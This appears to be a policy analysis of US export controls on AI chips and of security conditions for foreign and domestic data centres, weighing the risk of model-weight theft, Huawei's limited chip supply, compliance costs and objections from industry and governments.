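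Congress has come closest to a binding standard. In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, it told the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI systems it buys and put the terms into contracts. The framework could eventually affect the leading developers, since several of them sell to the department, but a company with no defence contracts can ignore it. Otherwise, debates over the annual defence bill have mostly concerned who gets the chips. The Senate's version of the 2026 act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Congress dropped that provision. The Chip Security Act, which may become part of the 2027 act, concerns the tracking of exported chips.

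| Measure | Who has to follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 | Companies building AI sites on federal land | Revoked in July 2025 |
| AI Action Plan | Federal agencies, as policy | Current, but not binding on companies |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Suppliers of AI systems to the Defense Department | Law; takes effect through contract terms |
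| FedRAMP | Cloud services sold to federal agencies | In force |
| Supplement No. 10 | Foreign sites, and American-owned sites abroad, with Data Center VEU status | Never enforced; rescinded |

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the protections.

The November 2026 rule creates another difference because, as WilmerHale describes it, its limit on remote access covers only chips sent to foreign countries. On that reading, a data centre in Johor needs a licence under this rule to rent 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company, but one in Virginia does not. Other rules still forbid the Virginia operator from supporting Chinese military intelligence, but an ordinary commercial rental seems legal. BIS describes the problem as one of "overseas data centers", although the Beijing company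 gets the same computing power either way.

Defenders of different rules for foreign and domestic sites have a good argument in the case of chips. The FBI can search a site in Texas, a court can freeze its owner's accounts, and a Treasury-led committee can block a Chinese investor from buying it. A foreign site lacks these protections and has to make up for them by contract.

This answer does not work for model weights, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a developer keeps a model at nine American sites, each with a 2 percent chance of theft per year, and at one foreign site with a 6 percent chance. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

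1 − (0.98⁹ × 0.94) ≈ 22 percent

Security conditions that made the foreign site as safe as the others would reduce the overall risk to 18 percent. Halving the risk at only the American sites would reduce it to 14 percent. A government that worries about stolen weights should therefore set the same handling rules wherever the best models are stored, starting at home, where most of the copies are. Equal terms would also make it easier to ask a Malaysian operator for dedicated drives and vetted administrators.

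### Do the conditions lower the exposure?

FedScoop reports that Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, said the January 2025 rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He was referring to the whole rule, but the claim is overstated when applied to its security conditions. A site that met every clause of Supplement No. 10 would have been close to SL3, enough to stop most criminals.

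A better objection is that the people most likely to divert chips would never have applied for the status. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that under the 2025 rule a company in most countries could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence. Twelve shell companies could therefore have imported about 20,000 H100s without agreeing to any security requirements, if nobody noticed they were connected. Strict conditions on large, visible operators may make little difference to smuggling unless BIS also checks small buyers.

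Unlike someone diverting chips, a thief who wants model weights cannot avoid the sites that meet the conditions if the developer stores the weights only there. The conditions should therefore help more against weight theft than against diversion, but officials have used them more against diversion. The November 2026 rule has detailed customer checks against diversion and remote access, but no requirements for storing weights.

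Some operators also can't do what BIS asks. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, points out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that colocation companies, which provide the building and power for other firms' servers, may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. Most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Customer checks will work at these sites only if BIS puts the duty on the company that owns the servers, as it did in Supplement No. 10, and new contracts let that company pass on information.

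### Will buyers accept, or turn to Huawei?

American chipmakers warned in 2025 that restrictions would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the Biden rule had sent "a message to 120 nations" that they might not be able to rely on America for AI. Nvidia similarly argued that the 2026 rule's limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to a second-hand account in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

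These warnings assume that Huawei has chips to sell. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that it lacked the capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China" and had no plan for full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei would supply limited volumes to some countries with especially strong demand. It had also recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, which a company trying to win customers from Nvidia would not normally do.

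Huawei's production target gives an idea of the scale. It aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, a figure that Tom's Hardware expected to fall short of demand. Each performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP. The whole year's output would come to:

750,000 × 8,000 = 6 billion TPP, or about 380,000 H100s

The two licences the Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain in November 2025 cover about 2.8 billion TPP. Huawei would have needed almost half of its annual production of this chip to replace the American offer to just these two Gulf companies. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the related 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia.

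The gap in quality is also large, though smaller than some comparisons suggest. Nvidia's H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice the Ascend 950's speed and equal to what Huawei promises for its Ascend 960DT in 2027. Tom's Hardware credits the H200 with 4,000 trillion, but that figure counts a shortcut for calculations that contain many zeros. For running finished models, memory bandwidth often matters more than speed, and the 950DT (4 terabytes a second) is close to the H200 (4.8). Nvidia's newest chip, the R200, is far ahead of all of these on both measures. A buyer who wants to train a leading model has no equal alternative to American chips, but Huawei's may be good enough for a ministry that wants to run an open model on its own servers.

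Some buyers are considering it:

- **Latin America.** Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported the company's interest in June.
- **Malaysia.** The government was leaning towards Ascend 910C chips for a RM2 billion ($494 million) national AI project in September, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*.
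- **Egypt.** Huawei was competing to build a government data centre, and the Trump administration was preparing a counterbid.
- **South Korea.** Huawei has begun commercial sales of its Ascend 950 chips through local partners, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), a Russian article that cites the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes.

Most of this is poor evidence that American conditions drive buyers away. South Korea is a close US partner, and its companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Malaysian companies could too in September, two months before BIS imposed the licence requirement, and their government said it wanted more control over national data. These buyers were apparently interested in Huawei for its price, its availability or their own independence. Egypt is a better test because BIS was still enforcing licence requirements for its country group,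 and the American response there was a better offer.

The Malaysian project is also small. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, about 60 times the size of the project, though that figure includes buildings and ordinary cloud services. After the November rule, Amir said, "We will comply". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects as soon as Washington communicated its requirements. A promise made before anyone has seen the conditions commits Malaysia to little, but a government with a ready substitute would not react this way.

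American law also discourages the switch. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (Nikakhtar, 2025) explains that BIS's warning about Ascend chips extends to any chip above the 3A090 threshold from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A bank or telephone company with American business would take a legal risk by using such chips. Buyers' acceptance therefore depends on this threat as well as on the quality of Nvidia's chips, and governments that resent the threat may look harder for alternatives.

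Washington's bargaining power is strong now but may not last. China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, wants to increase its advanced production fivefold over two years, although it still gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC. BIS could accidentally speed up this loss of bargaining power by licensing large sales of H200s to China, because Huawei's Chinese customers would then need fewer Ascend chips and Huawei would have more to export to Malaysia and Egypt.

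### What the conditions cost

Security measures would take up a larger share of a small operator's revenue than a large one's. Suppose guards, assessments and security staff cost $5 million a year at any site, and chips rent for $2 an hour. At full use, a site with 20,000 H100s takes in about $350 million a year and spends 1.4 percent of it on security. A site with 1,000 H100s takes in $17.5 million and spends 29 percent. Uniform conditions would therefore favour large companies, many of them American, unless BIS reduced the requirements for small sites that hold no valuable model weights.

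Delay can cost an operator more than security measures do. If 20,000 chips wait in a warehouse for 90 days while BIS considers an application, the operator loses about $86 million in rental income, enough to pay for 17 years of the assumed security measures. It can reduce the loss by applying before it orders the chips, but only if it knows the conditions in advance and BIS answers on time. An operator would often be better off with strict rules and a quick decision than with a long wait under lenient rules.

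Host countries bear some of the cost. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the November rule could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, or a little under $1 billion in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed.

The administration has also asked buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. The terms of recent licences for the United Arab Emirates included a dollar of such investment for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in the UAE, and the draft rule of March 2026 would have extended such commitments to anyone building a cluster of 200,000 or more GB300 chips. Tom's Hardware overstates the cost when it says similar terms would double the price of the hardware for other countries, because the buyer gets an asset in return. If a forced investment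 of $10 billion earned three percentage points less than the buyer's best alternative, the cost would be $300 million a year. That is still a large sum, and the investment does nothing to secure the chips.

Against these costs stands a gain that nobody has measured. A break-even calculation shows what a sceptic and a supporter would have to disagree about. If protecting the weights at a site costs $5 million a year, and a thief would save the $140 million in computing that a large training run costs, the measures pay for themselves when they lower the yearly chance of theft by 3.6 percentage points:

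5 ÷ 140 ≈ 0.036

A hostile government may value a leading model at far more than its computing cost, in which case a much smaller reduction in the risk of theft would justify the security spending. If an equally good open model will appear in six months, the stolen copy is worth less and the reduction has to be larger. The operator abroad pays for the security, but most of the gain goes to the developer and the United States, so few operators would do this much unless a condition of access or a customer required it.

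### Which objections are to conditions as such?

Most of the public opposition in 2025 was to other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Objection | Who made it | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| The rule controls technology found in ordinary gaming PCs | Nvidia | Scope of the worldwide licence requirement |
| Officials rushed the rule, and it will discourage the use of American technology | Information Technology Industry Council | The process, and worldwide controls in general |
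| Countries can't count on American supply | Microsoft | Limits on the number of chips |
| Some EU members become second-tier partners | European Commission | Division of countries into tiers |
| Common security standards were not designed for AI training | Foundation for American Innovation | Choice of standards |

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for software and AI companies, did not deny that there was a security problem, but it asked the incoming administration to withdraw the rule and work with industry on a replacement. The European Commission's spokesman said EU countries were an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", so they should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. He objected to any conditions at all, but only for allies, and BIS had already placed many EU members in the least restricted group.

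The Trump administration gave similar reasons for rejecting Biden's rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists harm to innovation and diplomacy and the burden on industry. The administration rejected the rule's caps and tiers, but not the idea that buyers should accept security terms. In March 2026 the Commerce Department called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but confirmed that it wanted to formalise the approach behind its Gulf agreements, which included security requirements. Its draft would have required pre-authorisation for orders of more than 1,000 GB300 chips, even from close allies that Biden's rule had mostly exempted, and buyers might have had to admit American inspectors.

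Industry was also divided. Steptoe notes that some AI companies publicly supported the diffusion rule. Anthropic was one, and in April 2025 it asked for stricter limits on sales without a licence and more money for enforcement. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, whereas Nvidia earns more when more countries can buy its chips. Megaspeed alone bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years, so a chipmaker that screens its customers strictly can lose a lot of revenue.

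Analysts at Washington think tanks mostly argue about how to attach conditions. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security argued in 2025 that the United States should use partnerships to shape where the world's AI data centres are built. John Villasenor of Brookings was more hostile to the diffusion rule, arguing that it would undermine American leadership by giving other countries a reason to find different suppliers. His objection would apply to almost any demanding condition, and its strength depends on how soon Huawei has chips to spare.
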